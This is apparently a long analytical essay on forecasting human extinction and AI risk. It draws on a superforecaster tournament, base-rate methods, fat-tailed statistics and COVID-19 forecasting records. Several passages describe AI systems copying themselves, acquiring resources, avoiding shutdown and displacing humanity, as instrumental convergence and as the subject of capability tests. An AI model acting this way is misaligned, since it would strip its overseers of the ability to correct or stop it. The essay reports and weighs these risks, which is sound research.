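- nobody knows how to align AI with human values;
- developers have incentives to be careless;
- systems with quite different goals might all find it useful to gather resources and avoid being shut down, an idea known as instrumental convergence.

If anything, the sceptics gave the more complete account of the other side's case. The researchers grouped each side's own arguments under six headings. The sceptics' account of the concerned case covered five of these, while the concerned group's account of the sceptical case covered four. It left out the lack of evidence that AI systems would want to harm people, and the view that 2100 is too early for an AI that could kill everyone. The second omission is striking because timing turned out to be one of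 the groups' main disagreements. But each person could name only three arguments, so a missing heading doesn't prove that the group was unaware of the argument.

Summarising an argument is a fairly easy test of understanding. The researchers judged how well the lists matched, and did not ask participants during the project whether the other side had understood them. A harder test would ask sceptics to tell other sceptics' statements from imitations written by concerned participants. Some participants felt misunderstood. Seven of the 11 sceptics were satisfied with the other group and one was dissatisfied. Among the concerned participants, six were satisfied and three were dissatisfied.

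Rosenberg and colleagues call the results "moderate evidence" against the idea that low engagement caused the disagreement, and that seems about right. If ignorance or boredom had been the main reason for the low forecasts, 80 hours of reading and argument should have raised them noticeably, but the sceptics' median rose by only 0.02 percentage points.

The evidence is at most moderate because the sample was small and the institute chose participants for their disagreement. The 1% limit excluded any superforecaster already worried by the arguments, and the search for good reasoning excluded the least attentive. The project therefore shows that a careful superforecaster can know the case for danger and still put the risk near 0.1%, but not that the typical superforecaster in the XPT knew that case. The project also had no comparison group of similar sceptics who skipped the reading and the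 calls.

Rosenberg and colleagues accept that a deeper understanding might take longer than 80 hours. But Karger said, in an interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, that he saw no evidence that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement.

### What would change their minds

Much of the work went into finding cruxes, which are questions that will be answered by 2030 and whose answers would be expected to change people's forecasts for 2100. The researchers and participants came up with about 250 ideas. Participants made ten-minute forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour each on four of the most promising.

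One of the best questions concerned METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Participants estimated the chance that METR or a similar body would find, by 2030, that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They also said what their forecast for 2100 would be after such a finding. In a typical pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between their forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

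That small change is an average over both possible answers. In the same interview, Karger said the sceptics gave the finding only about a 1% chance, but would raise their forecast of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% if it happened. They evidently understood why this laboratory result matters, since it would make them ten times as worried. A low forecast also limits the expected change. A sceptic who now says 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later saying 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%.

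The two groups mostly wanted to know different things. The concerned group's best cruxes tended to be about alignment and research on it, while the sceptics' tended to be about new lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. Near-term economic effects, a common topic in arguments about AI, mattered little to either group.

Both groups also expected to learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because a trusted peer changing their mind would suggest surprising new information, but it could also be deference, in which case the sceptics are as prone to it as the people who work on AI risk.

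### What remained in dispute

Many of the sceptics regarded their own forecasts as worryingly high. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

Some of the disagreement was about whether anyone would survive. The concerned group gave a median probability of 32% that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, while the sceptics gave 1%. These medians differ by a factor of 32, compared with about 170 for existential catastrophe at the end of the project. On a logarithmic scale, the possibility of survivors accounts for roughly a third of the gap on existential catastrophe.

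Timing was another large part of the disagreement. For the next thousand years, the sceptics' median forecast was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%, on a question that covered extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the population through misaligned AI, and a fall in average human well-being below 4 out of 10. The concerned group put most of its 40% before 2100, while the sceptics spread their 30% more evenly. At a constant yearly rate, 30% over a thousand years would be only about 2.7% by 2100, so a sceptic can be seriously worried about AI and still give a low forecast for this century. But the two groups agree less than these medians suggest, because the question covered milder outcomes as well as a longer period.

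Of the dates the two groups forecast, they differed most on when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, although both groups thought AI would very probably surpass people at most cognitive work by 2100. Some sceptics expected a long tail of tasks to still need humans, and thought AI would need strong physical abilities before it could do severe harm. They also started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, whereas the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived.

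## Do generalists expect too much normality?

The sceptics start from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. This is a normalcy prior, the expectation that things will go on much as before. Forecasters often have good reason for it. If a kind of disaster has been rare in comparable conditions, the base rate supports a low probability. Normalcy bias is the error of keeping that expectation after conditions have changed or when the evidence counts against it.

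A low forecast alone doesn't show whether the forecaster has a normalcy bias or is using the base rate sensibly. Suppose two neighbours live below a volcano that erupts about once in 300 years, and both put the chance of an eruption this year at 0.3%. Then the ground begins to swell. One neighbour raises the estimate to 20%, while the other stays at 0.3%. The second neighbour has a normalcy bias, but nobody could have seen this from the forecasts made before the ground swelled.

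With human extinction, forecasters also have to decide what counts as comparable conditions, and the answer depends enormously on that choice.

### One rule, very different answers

The rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised in the eighteenth century, turns a track record into a probability, even for an event that has never happened. If the event has happened s times in n equal trials, the chance that it happens in the next trial is

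(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

The formula assumes that, before the first trial, every rate between 0% and 100% was equally likely. Each trial without the event makes high rates less likely. After n such trials, the average of all possible rates, weighted by how likely each one now is, is 1 ÷ (n + 2).

Humans have survived for about 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. By Laplace's rule of succession, the chance of extinction in the next century is 1 in 2,002, or about 0.05%.

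A forecaster could instead start the record when nuclear weapons appeared. From 1945 to 2022, 77 years passed without a nuclear war that ended civilisation. If an event has not happened in n years, the chance that it happens at least once in the next m years is m ÷ (n + m + 1). For the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, that is 78 ÷ 156, or 50%.

These answers differ by a factor of 1,000. They concern different events, since some people might survive the end of civilisation, but that explains only part of the difference. If just one civilisation-ending war in 20 killed everyone, the nuclear record would imply a 2.5% chance of extinction, which is still 50 times the figure from the species' record.

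The table applies the same formula to four records.

| Record without the event | Length | Chance of the event, 2022 to 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction of the genus *Homo* | 2 million years | 0.004% |
| Extinction of *Homo sapiens* | 200,000 years | 0.04% |
| Extinction of *Homo sapiens*, counted in births | About 100 billion births | 9% |
| Civilisation-ending nuclear war | 77 years | 50% |

The row on births assumes that the current rate of roughly 130 million a year continues. It resembles the Doomsday Argument, the argument that if each person is a random draw from everyone who will ever live, we are unlikely to be among the very first. According to Williams, some participants in the XPT used that argument to estimate how many people are still to be born.

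Changing the rule's starting assumption doesn't reconcile the answers. A common alternative assumption, which gives more weight to rates near 0% and 100%, lowers the nuclear figure to about 29% and roughly halves the figure for the species.

A short record also provides little evidence about the size of the risk. The chance of getting through 77 years without a civilisation-ending war was 46% if the true risk was 1% a year, and 93% if it was 0.1%. The record therefore favours the lower risk by only two to one. Assuming a constant yearly risk, it favours the XPT superforecasters' median for nuclear catastrophe by 2100 (4%) over the experts' (8%) by only 1.04 to 1.

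### What the survival of the species rules out

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, use humanity's survival record more cautiously. They calculate how well each possible extinction rate fits the fact that humans are still here, without assuming in advance which rates are likely. If the risk of extinction is a constant μ per year, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt).

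If the risk of natural extinction were 1 in 14,000 a year, humanity's chance of lasting 200,000 years would be below one in a million, so the risk almost certainly isn't that high. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance would be about one in ten, so that rate is unlikely but not absurd. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about 2 million years ago, lowers the one-in-ten limit to 1 in 870,000 a year. Over 78 years, these three limits come to about 0.56%, 0.09% and 0.009%. Both groups in the XPT gave about 0.004% for extinction through natural disasters other than disease, which is below the strictest limit.

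The limits also fit the survival of *Homo erectus* for more than 1.7 million years and the typical extinction rates of mammals. Archaeologists have found that people in South Africa thrived both before and after the largest volcanic eruption of the past 2 million years, which happened 74,000 years ago. The frequency of huge eruptions, which one estimate puts at one every 17,000 years, therefore need not conflict with the limits.

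This calculation doesn't apply to new technologies, because it works only for risks that have stayed constant or fallen over the whole period. It also can't exclude much when the record is short. If the yearly risk of civilisation-ending nuclear war were 3%, there would have been about a one-in-ten chance of 77 years without one, and there would be a 90% chance of one in the next 78. At that one-in-ten threshold, the upper limit on the risk of nuclear war is therefore a thousand times higher than the 0.09% limit for natural extinction. AI systems that surpass people at everything have no record yet, so the method can't set any limit on their risk.

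Some dangers are partly natural, such as a disease that would once have stayed local but that modern travel can spread. The limits still help a little with these dangers. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that anyone who thinks a natural disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year must also think that modern conditions have multiplied the old risk at least 14 times.

They conclude that the risks people create are probably greater than natural ones, but admit that this is far more speculative. They cite President Kennedy, who put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, the risk in that year alone would have been over four times their loosest limit on natural risk. This calculation relies on a politician's guess and an assumed fraction, so it is more an illustration than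 a measurement.

### Only survivors can look back

People can check the historical record only if humans have survived, so they will find survival whether the yearly risk of extinction was tiny or large. Survival alone is therefore weak evidence that the risk was low.

The length of the record is better evidence. Suppose extinction typically came within 1,000 years, and a species normally needed a million years to develop science. Nearly all of the few species that developed science before going extinct would have done so unusually fast. Their scientists would look back on about 1,000 years of survival, whereas humans look back on 200,000. When Snyder-Beattie and colleagues allowed for survivorship bias in this way, their limits rose by less than a factor of two, however slowly science was expected to appear.

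The correction fails if science takes a nearly fixed, long time to develop. If no species could develop it in under 200,000 years, every scientist would find a record of survival at least that long, and could infer nothing from it about the risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such a fixed delay implausible. At an average of one extinction every 10,000 years, the chance of surviving for 200,000 years is about two in a billion, so for a risk that high to go undetected, developing science faster would have to be even less likely. They also note that art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

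People able to ask the question already existed in 1945, when the record for nuclear war begins. By the same reasoning, survivorship bias distorts the record since then less than the record's short length does.

### Do superforecasters just project the past?

The superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1%, about 25 times what the rule of succession gives based on humanity's record of survival, so they weren't simply assuming that humanity will survive because it always has. They also departed from the historical record where it was alarming. For example, they put the chance of a major natural plague far below the historical rate.

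Better medicine was a good reason to move away from the base rate, but travel has also changed. The complex systems scientist Yaneer Bar-Yam has argued that more long-distance travel makes very large pandemics more likely, so that the gaps between past pandemics are a poor guide to the present. A forecaster who adjusts for medicine but ignores the growth in travel would show normalcy bias, despite appearing to have moved away from the base rate.

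XPT participants also forecast when humanity would go extinct. Williams reports a median answer of the year 15,000 for superforecasters and 6261 for experts. The superforecasters' median forecasts put the chance of extinction at 1% by 2100 and 5% by 2250. Together with their median extinction date, these forecasts imply an average yearly risk of about 0.013% up to 2100, 0.027% from then until 2250, and 0.005% afterwards. The experts' answers imply about 0.08% a year up to 2100 and 0.015% afterwards.

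Both groups therefore seem to expect a dangerous period followed by a safer one, though superforecasters expect the dangerous period to come later. This idea is known as the time-of-perils hypothesis, and participants disagreed about whether it was plausible. The yearly figures are rough, because they come from medians of separate questions and few people can have thought hard about the year 15,000. But they suggest that if superforecasters have a normalcy bias, it affects how soon they expect things to change more than whether they expect change at all.

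### Can yes-or-no forecasts capture extreme losses?

Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, raise a different objection, which would apply even to unbiased forecasters. They argue that single-number forecasts are useless for quantities with fat tails, where a few extreme cases account for most of the total. Pandemic deaths have very fat tails, while people's heights have thin ones, since one very tall person barely changes the average of a thousand. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, studied 2,500 years of pandemics and concluded that averages of past death tolls are a misleading guide to the risk.

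More data may not help. For a fat-tailed distribution in which a fifth of the cases account for four-fifths of the total, a researcher would need about 100 trillion observations to estimate the average as reliably as they could with 30 observations from a bell curve.

Tournament questions usually ask only whether something will pass a threshold. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, set out what that misses. Let K be the threshold and P(x) the probability that the loss exceeds x. The expected loss from events above the threshold is

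K × P(K) + ∫ P(x) dx, with the integral running from K upwards

A forecast of P(K) gives only the part before the plus sign. Suppose two forecasters both give a 1% chance that a war will kill more than 10 million people. That part is then 100,000 expected deaths for both. The rest depends on the tail index α, which is lower for fatter tails. In a standard fat-tailed distribution, the whole expression is K × P(K) × α ÷ (α − 1). If one forecaster's α is 3 and the other's is 1.1, the first expects 150,000 deaths and the second expects 1.1 million, but they would get the same score. If α is 1 or less, the formula gives no finite answer, though real deaths can't exceed the world's population.

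Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, in *False Dichotomy Alert*, reply that deciding when to take precautions also requires estimating probabilities. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo accept that some warnings are frivolous, and would limit strict precaution to systemic risks that multiply, such as contagion. Tetlock and his co-authors doubt that anyone can identify frivolous warnings without judging how likely they are to come true. Without such judgments, anyone with a frightening enough story could veto genetically modified crops or a particle collider.

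Tetlock and Taleb tried to write a joint paper in 2013 but never finished it. Karger and colleagues say this was partly because Tetlock didn't accept that making institutions robust to shocks could replace estimating probabilities. Protecting against every extreme event is very expensive, so governments have to set priorities, which requires some view of which events are more likely.

Tetlock and colleagues also concede that there are good statistical reasons to expect the benefits of their selection and training methods to fall towards zero as events become rarer. Nobody knows how rare an event must be before the benefits disappear, and when they wrote, nobody had tested whether the methods produce teams that can handle such risks. The two sides are close on this point, which weakens any argument that the superforecasters' 1% must be right because they won geopolitical tournaments.

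Taleb and Tetlock, with their respective co-authors, still disagree about whether better yes-or-no forecasts help anyone decide. Taleb and colleagues doubt that refining the chance of a clash in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would matter in practice. Tetlock and his co-authors ask what a prudent US president would have done in autumn 2019 if the chance of a pandemic in 2020 had risen from 1% to 10%. Both examples are convincing, because a tenfold change matters far more than a change of two percentage points. The XPT's sixfold gap on extinction is much more like the pandemic example.

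The objection about the size of losses matters less for extinction than for catastrophe. The loss from extinction is fixed, so its probability is the number a decision-maker needs, but the XPT's catastrophe question covered any death toll from a tenth of humanity to everyone.

Fat tails do raise a question about how much lower the groups put the risk of extinction than the risk of catastrophe. If the same power law held up to extinction, a disaster ten times as deadly would be 10^(−α) times as likely. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo put α for pandemics below 1, which would mean that more than one in ten pandemics that killed a tenth of humanity would kill everyone. The XPT's median forecasts for natural pathogens imply about one in 85 for experts and one in 550 for superforecasters.

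Both groups must therefore expect the tail to end well before extinction, and there is a sensible reason to think so. *Extinction of the human species* notes that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across the wide range of environments where people live, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. The last isolated groups would be much harder to reach than people in cities. But no recorded pandemic has come close to causing extinction, so neither statistics nor forecasting scores can show how quickly probabilities fall in the tail.

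### Slow change or displacement

In the 2023 project, the sceptics started from the premise that change is slow, while the concerned group started from the premise that more capable species displace less capable ones. These premises amount to two reference classes for advanced AI, and there is a good case for using each.

One point in the sceptics' favour is that technologies need factories, energy and customers before they can transform anything, which take time. People also respond to danger. Rosenberg and colleagues quote a sceptic they call James, who expected that evidence of dangerous abilities in AI would lead people to work harder on alignment and safeguards. To cause extinction before 2100, a disaster would have to happen despite these delays and precautions, and then kill even the last survivors. Someone who expected every predicted upheaval to come late or not at all would probably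 have been right far more often than wrong.

Past change was slow partly because people had to do the work, so this premise may not hold if AI systems take over research and production. Some of the delays may then shrink or disappear. A forecaster who applies the usual pace to AI has already assumed that AI won't take over this work soon.

The Forecasting Research Institute describes the concerned group as believing that humanity's prospects are grim as soon as AI is much more capable than people. This premise doesn't require malice or a long chain of unlikely events. Humans wiped out other animals mostly by hunting them or taking their land, without setting out to exterminate them. Not all the victims were helpless. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think our own lineage probably drove some other human species to extinction. For a species that meets a much more capable one, the base rate of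 extinction is far above 0.05% a century.

However, humans displaced all of these mammals, so the dozens of extinctions are evidence from only one highly capable species, not dozens of independent cases. Many other animals survived the arrival of humans. People also design AI systems and can test them before release, while the extinct mammals had no such control over humans. The extinctions took thousands of years in some regions. An AI might act faster, but the comparison doesn't show how much faster.

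A forecaster who is unsure which premise fits can give some weight to each. Suppose the concerned group's final median of 20% for an existential catastrophe by 2100 is right if displacement is the better comparison. Then the sceptics' forecast of 0.12% implies at most a 0.6% chance that displacement is the better comparison. That is a very confident judgement to make between two loose historical analogies. The sceptics could reply that displacement may well be the right comparison in the long run but that 2100 is too soon, which fits their much higher forecast for the next thousand years.

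### Telling a sound prior from a bias

One test for normalcy bias is whether forecasters would respond to evidence. The median sceptic in the 2023 project would have raised their risk forecast tenfold if METR had found the dangerous abilities it tests for, which doesn't look like normalcy bias. But individual responses varied. A sceptic called Blake gave such a finding a 15% chance, but would have raised a forecast of 0.20% only to 0.22%. Yael, in the concerned group, would have gone from 22.9% to 30.5%. Blake's odds would have risen by a tenth and Yael's by about half.

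Sceptics were also more likely than concerned participants to say that an event wouldn't change their forecast at all, even when the event was good news. Both groups gave a 5% chance that, by 2030, experts would agree on a theoretical solution to the alignment problem. If that happened, the median concerned participant would have lowered their estimate of the risk from 25% to 2%, while the sceptics wouldn't have changed theirs. People with a normalcy bias should discount bad news in particular, so ignoring good and bad theoretical news alike looks more like a general distrust of theory.

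These are all predictions about how people would react, and they might react differently when the news arrived. Karger and colleagues proposed a more direct test as part of training for tournaments on existential risk. Forecasters would practise in simulated worlds, some of which stay near their long-term trend while others grow exponentially. A forecaster with a sound prior should learn to tell them apart, while one with a normalcy bias should keep predicting stability even in the worlds with exponential growth. But skills learned on one subject often fail to carry over to another, so success with a simulated climate might be little evidence of skill at forecasting AI.

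Real events would be more convincing evidence. Researchers could choose 50 unrelated questions about possible breaks with the past, in fields from energy to disease, and fix the list before anyone knew the answers. This would prevent critics from picking only the surprises that happened and defenders from picking only the false alarms. If forecasters gave each break a 2% chance and were well calibrated, four or more breaks would occur about 2% of the time. If the true chance was 10%, four or more would occur about 75% of the time. Advances in AI, which both kinds of forecasters have tended to underestimate, could supply only a few of the 50 questions, because they often come together and so don't count as separate surprises.

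## What did COVID-19 show about generalists and epidemiologists?

COVID-19 was a break with the past, and both generalists and specialists made forecasts about it as it unfolded. In the best-known forecast, on 20 February 2020, a group of superforecasters gave a 3% chance that the World Health Organization (WHO) would report more than 200,000 cases a month later, according to Slate Star Codex's *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* (2020). The count had passed 200,000 by 19 March.

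Specialists were making forecasts at the same time. *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (McAndrew and Reich, 2022) reports on 13 weekly surveys, from mid-February to mid-May 2020, in which infectious disease modellers forecast the US outbreak. Forty-one modellers took part, about 19 in an average week. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) compared 140 UK experts with 2,086 UK laypeople, nearly all of whom answered between 7 and 12 April 2020.

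The table lists the main forecasts by date. Single numbers are medians, and ranges are meant to have an 80% chance of containing the outcome.

| Date (2020) | Forecasters | Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 February | Superforecasters | Over 200,000 cases worldwide by 20 March | 3% | Happened |
| 13 March | Superforecasters | Same | 13% | Happened |
| 16–17 March | US modellers | US cases by 22 March | 7,061 to 24,180 | 33,404 |
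| 16–17 March | US modellers | US cases by 29 March | 10,500 to 81,500 | 139,061 |
| 16–17 March | US modellers | Over 250,000 US deaths in 2020 | 45% | Happened |
| 7–12 April | UK experts | UK deaths in 2020 | 30,000 | 75,346 |
| 7–12 April | UK laypeople | Same | 20,000 | 75,346 |
| 4–5 May | US modellers | US deaths in 2020 | 256,000 | 336,802 |
| 4–5 May | Metaculus users | Same | 197,000 | 336,802 |

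The US death toll is the COVID Tracking Project's count. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) later put it at 379,705, which makes the forecasts' errors even larger.

### The first weeks

The superforecasters were slow to change their minds. The Winton Centre's *New blog* notes that two weeks after giving 3%, they saw no reason to revise it. Figures in *Superforecaster Fridays* (2020), a bulletin from the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group, are consistent with this. At their most confident, in early March, the superforecasters gave a 96% chance of between 100,000 and 200,000 cases, leaving at most 4% for more than 200,000. They raised that chance to 13% only after the WHO declared a pandemic.

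Even 13% looks low given the data available that day. The WHO's count on 12 March was 125,288, after daily rises of about 5,000 and then 7,000. Eurasia Group extended the rise in a straight line to around 190,000 by 20 March, then warned that faster growth could easily take the count past 200,000. But the latest rise was already 5.9% of the previous day's total, up from 4.4% the day before. Steady growth at 5.9% a day would have taken the count to about 198,000 by 20 March.

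The danger was harder to see in February because most of the early cases were in China. Suppose one country has contained the disease after 80,000 cases, while the rest of the world has 1,000 cases and the number there doubles every four days. The world total rises from 81,000 to only about 91,000 after two weeks, then reaches 208,000 after four. Similarly, anyone who watched the world total in the real outbreak would have seen little change for two weeks, while the count outside China was already growing fast enough to matter.

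The people who wrote the questions didn't expect such growth either. On 21 February, Good Judgment Open's *How many fatalities caused by the Wuhan coronavirus (COVID-19) will the World* (2020) asked the public how many deaths the WHO would report by 1 June. The highest option was "More than 5,500", and the count passed that number by 15 March.

Giving a 3% chance once to something that then happens doesn't prove bad judgement, though the outcome favours a forecaster who said 30% over one who said 3% by ten to one. This forecast is also famous because it failed, so it is a poor guide to how superforecasters did on other pandemic questions.

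The disease modellers also started badly. In their first four surveys, up to 9 March, their combined forecast of US cases at the end of the week was on average 51% too low. In the first five, the typical modeller scored worse than a hypothetical "unskilled forecaster" who gave equal probability to every number between the lowest and highest that any modeller had proposed. Recchia and colleagues infer from a published chart that the true count for 29 March was higher than 15 of the 18 modellers had thought possible.

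The modellers did better as a group. McAndrew and Reich averaged their probabilities into one forecast, and its 90% range contained the true number of cases in all 13 weeks. A well-calibrated 90% range should miss about one week in ten and has about a 25% chance of no misses in 13 independent weeks, so this result is good but plausible for a well-calibrated forecast. Averaging probabilities keeps the views of the few people who expect something extreme. Researchers usually report XPT results as the median of many individual forecasts, which largely discards those views.

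### Forecasts for the end of 2020

The modellers were much better at recognising how serious the pandemic would be than at forecasting the next week's cases. In mid-March, when fewer than 100 people in the United States had died, they gave a 66% chance of more than 100,000 deaths by the end of the year. In late March, a computer model that the federal government used predicted 81,000 deaths and an end to the outbreak by early August.

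Tetlock drew a similar contrast in Penn Today's *Superforecasters are making eerily accurate predictions about COVID-19*. He thought the experts had been "really good at warning us about the fundamental danger" but might adapt less nimbly as the crisis developed. This fits what he and Karger expected of specialists in their 2022 proposal, but in the earliest weeks the superforecasters were the ones who failed to adapt.

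The UK experts underestimated deaths by a factor of 2.5. Recchia and colleagues also asked everyone to estimate the number of infections and the share of infected people who would die, and to give ranges with a 75% chance of containing each correct answer. The table gives the median answers. "Numerate" laypeople scored in the top quarter on a maths test.

| | Experts | Numerate laypeople | All laypeople | Outcome |
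|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK infections in 2020 | 4 million | 800,000 | 250,000 | 6.4 million |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 9.5 | 30 | 40 | 11.8 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, world | 10 | 30 | 50 | 4.55 |
| Average number of answers (out of four) inside a person's ranges | 1.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 3 if well calibrated |

The outcomes for infections and death rates are estimates, because nobody could count every infection. The experts were overconfident, but the laypeople were more so, and being good with numbers helped them only a little. Knowledge of the subject clearly mattered, though some of the experts' lead may have come simply from having read early estimates of the death rate.

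The study doesn't compare epidemiologists with skilled generalists. The researchers recruited 140 experts through social media, of whom only 19 were epidemiologists and 65 were statisticians. The laypeople came from online survey panels and had no track record as forecasters.

### When forecasting crowds joined in

A more direct comparison began in late April, when users of the forecasting website Metaculus started answering the US modellers' questions. They had only 30 hours to enter their forecasts, so that neither group had much more time than the other to see new data.

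On four probability questions, the crowd's average Brier score was 0.30 and the modellers' was 0.66, where 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. On four numerical questions, the crowd's median was off by 11.2% on average and the modellers' by 25.8%. Metaculus calculated these figures itself, leaving out one question whose wording led some of the crowd to forecast the wrong day. With that question included, the average scores on the probability questions are about 0.46 for the crowd and 0.68 for the modellers.

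The crowd's lead on the number questions depends heavily on one question about new cases a day in Georgia. The modellers forecast 1,044 if the state loosened its restrictions and 487 if it didn't, and the actual figure was 659. The comparison uses the 1,044 forecast, but McAndrew and Reich judge that the second scenario was closer to what happened. Without Georgia, the average errors are 12.8% for the crowd and 14.9% for the modellers. The modellers were closer on deaths nationally and in Illinois, and the crowd was closer on deaths in Louisiana.

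With so few questions, a few new results could change which group is ahead. A commenter on the forum post *A quick and crude comparison of epidemiological expert forecasts* first reported that the experts had generally beaten Metaculus, then added an update that Metaculus was ahead once there was more data.

The modellers did better on deaths by the end of the year. In early May, their median forecast for US deaths in 2020 was 256,000, and the crowd's was 197,000. Both were too low. The crowd was also more confident, with an 80% range that reached only 460,000, compared with 1.2 million for the modellers. This is only one question, but the specialists gave a higher forecast than the generalists, as in the XPT, and here the specialists were closer to the outcome.

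Later studies, over more weeks and diseases, found little difference between experts and other forecasters:

- In a UK forecasting challenge, Bosse (2024) found no strong difference between self-described experts and others. The groups were small. *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* gives medians of 8 experts and 10 or 11 non-experts for two-week forecasts. Each group did worse alone than the two combined.
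- Sell, Warmbrod and colleagues (2021), in *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting*, followed 562 volunteers through 61 questions on 19 diseases over 15 months. The combined forecast beat every individual.
- Leech and Yagudin's review, which they posted as technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb (2022), in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, mentions an unpublished extension of that disease study. It set a crowd of forecasters against a crowd of experts and gave the forecasters an advantage of about 3%.

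According to *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time*, people generally beat statistical models at forecasting COVID-19 cases, but combined models beat combined human forecasts of deaths in both studies that tested this. The same was true when the researchers counted only self-declared experts. This is probably because deaths follow cases after a fairly regular delay, which a model can calculate. Cases also depend on testing, new rules and public behaviour, which people can read about in the news.

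### Normalcy bias, missing data or misread growth?

All three probably contributed to the early errors. The data were certainly poor. Between early March and late April, the modellers' median estimates of the share of US infections that tests had found ranged from 6% to 16%. Some later studies suggest the share may have been as low as 0.1%, and most put the number of infections in early March 100 to 1,000 times higher than the modellers had. As testing expanded, it found infections that earlier testing would have missed, so reported cases could grow faster than actual infections. Better judgement could have led to wider ranges, but it could not have corrected the data.

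Missing data can't explain everything, because the WHO's count on 12 March was public and the calculation from it is simple. Laypeople in the UK survey thought the disease was more than three times as deadly as it was in the UK, yet they still expected far too few deaths because they underestimated infections by a factor of about 25. They seem to have misjudged how far the disease would spread, since people who refused to believe in a disaster would be unlikely to have exaggerated how deadly it was. Recchia and colleagues mention a similar failure in Germany, where deaths passed the median end-of-year forecast from a mid-March survey within 16 days.

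The superforecasters' two weeks at 3% are the best evidence of normalcy bias, but they did respond to other news. Good Judgment's *Will coronavirus cause a US recession in 2020* reports that they doubled their probability of a recession from 18% in January to 36% in March. They also had some reason to expect that governments would contain the disease. In 2014 the CDC warned that there could be a million Ebola cases by the end of the year, but there were about 30,000. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of Ebola forecasts from that outbreak, which found that four of the seven "best-case" forecasts still predicted more deaths than occurred. Always extending exponential growth, as would have been right for COVID-19, would have produced large errors for Ebola.

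Slate Star Codex argues that the real failure was that officials and journalists waited for proof, when a 10% chance of disaster would have justified precautions. Almost nobody could have known in mid-February how bad the pandemic would be, and the stock market had just reached a record high. This argument is sound, but it doesn't excuse the superforecasters' forecast. According to the essay, probably nobody should have put the chance of disaster below 10% once Wuhan was in lockdown. The superforecasters gave a 3% chance to 200,000 cases worldwide, which alone would have been much milder than such a disaster.

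### How much carries over to extinction

The pandemic gives some evidence against one simple form of the self-selection argument, that people who make a career of studying epidemics will tend to exaggerate them. In early 2020, epidemiologists forecast too few cases and deaths, although they had exaggerated Ebola six years earlier. However, most disease modellers don't belong to the risk community, and their COVID-19 forecasts started from counts of actual cases. Prior beliefs can affect a forecast more when there are no such counts.

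For the same reason, the modellers' success in forecasting deaths by the end of the year only weakly supports the XPT's experts. Epidemiologists have studied many epidemics and know how infections spread, whereas AI specialists have no past cases of AI systems causing mass death to learn from. From 9 March onwards, the modellers also saw how their previous forecasts had done, and their accuracy improved, but nobody forecasting extinction by 2100 can get such feedback.

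The scale was different too. The UK's 75,346 deaths in 2020 were about 0.11% of its population, and under the XPT's definition a catastrophe must kill a share of humanity about 90 times as large. A forecaster who learned from COVID-19 to take exponential growth seriously would still have to judge whether a far deadlier disease could reach the last isolated communities, and COVID-19 provides almost no evidence on that.

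The dozens of COVID-19 questions also amount to far fewer separate tests, because the answers all depended on the course of one pandemic. These forecasts were also all made after the outbreak started, whereas XPT participants estimated how likely disasters were over many decades, most of them with no sign yet that they were coming. A closer parallel would be to ask both groups in 2015 how likely a new disease was to kill at least a million people within ten years. If superforecasters had said 2% and epidemiologists 20%, the pandemic would favour the epidemiologists' forecast by ten to one.

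## Does accuracy on short-run questions show whom to believe about 2100?

A single pandemic can't show which group forecasts better in general, but the XPT's own short-run questions cover several subjects. The organisers included them partly to learn whether people who forecast the next few years well also agree about the long run. By mid-2025, 38 questions had resolved, covering bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored the answers. The Institute counts 172 questions in the tournament, apparently treating each date as a separate question.

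Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which wasn't statistically significant. If scores follow a bell curve, a random member of the best group would beat a random member of the worst about 55% of the time. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than the educated members of the public who answered the same questions. The public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

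In their 2022 proposal, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock expected superforecasters to predict more accurately than specialists. These results don't support that, at least for specialists willing to spend months on a forecasting tournament.

### Why predicting no change works so well

Individual superforecasters and experts were no more accurate than two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly.

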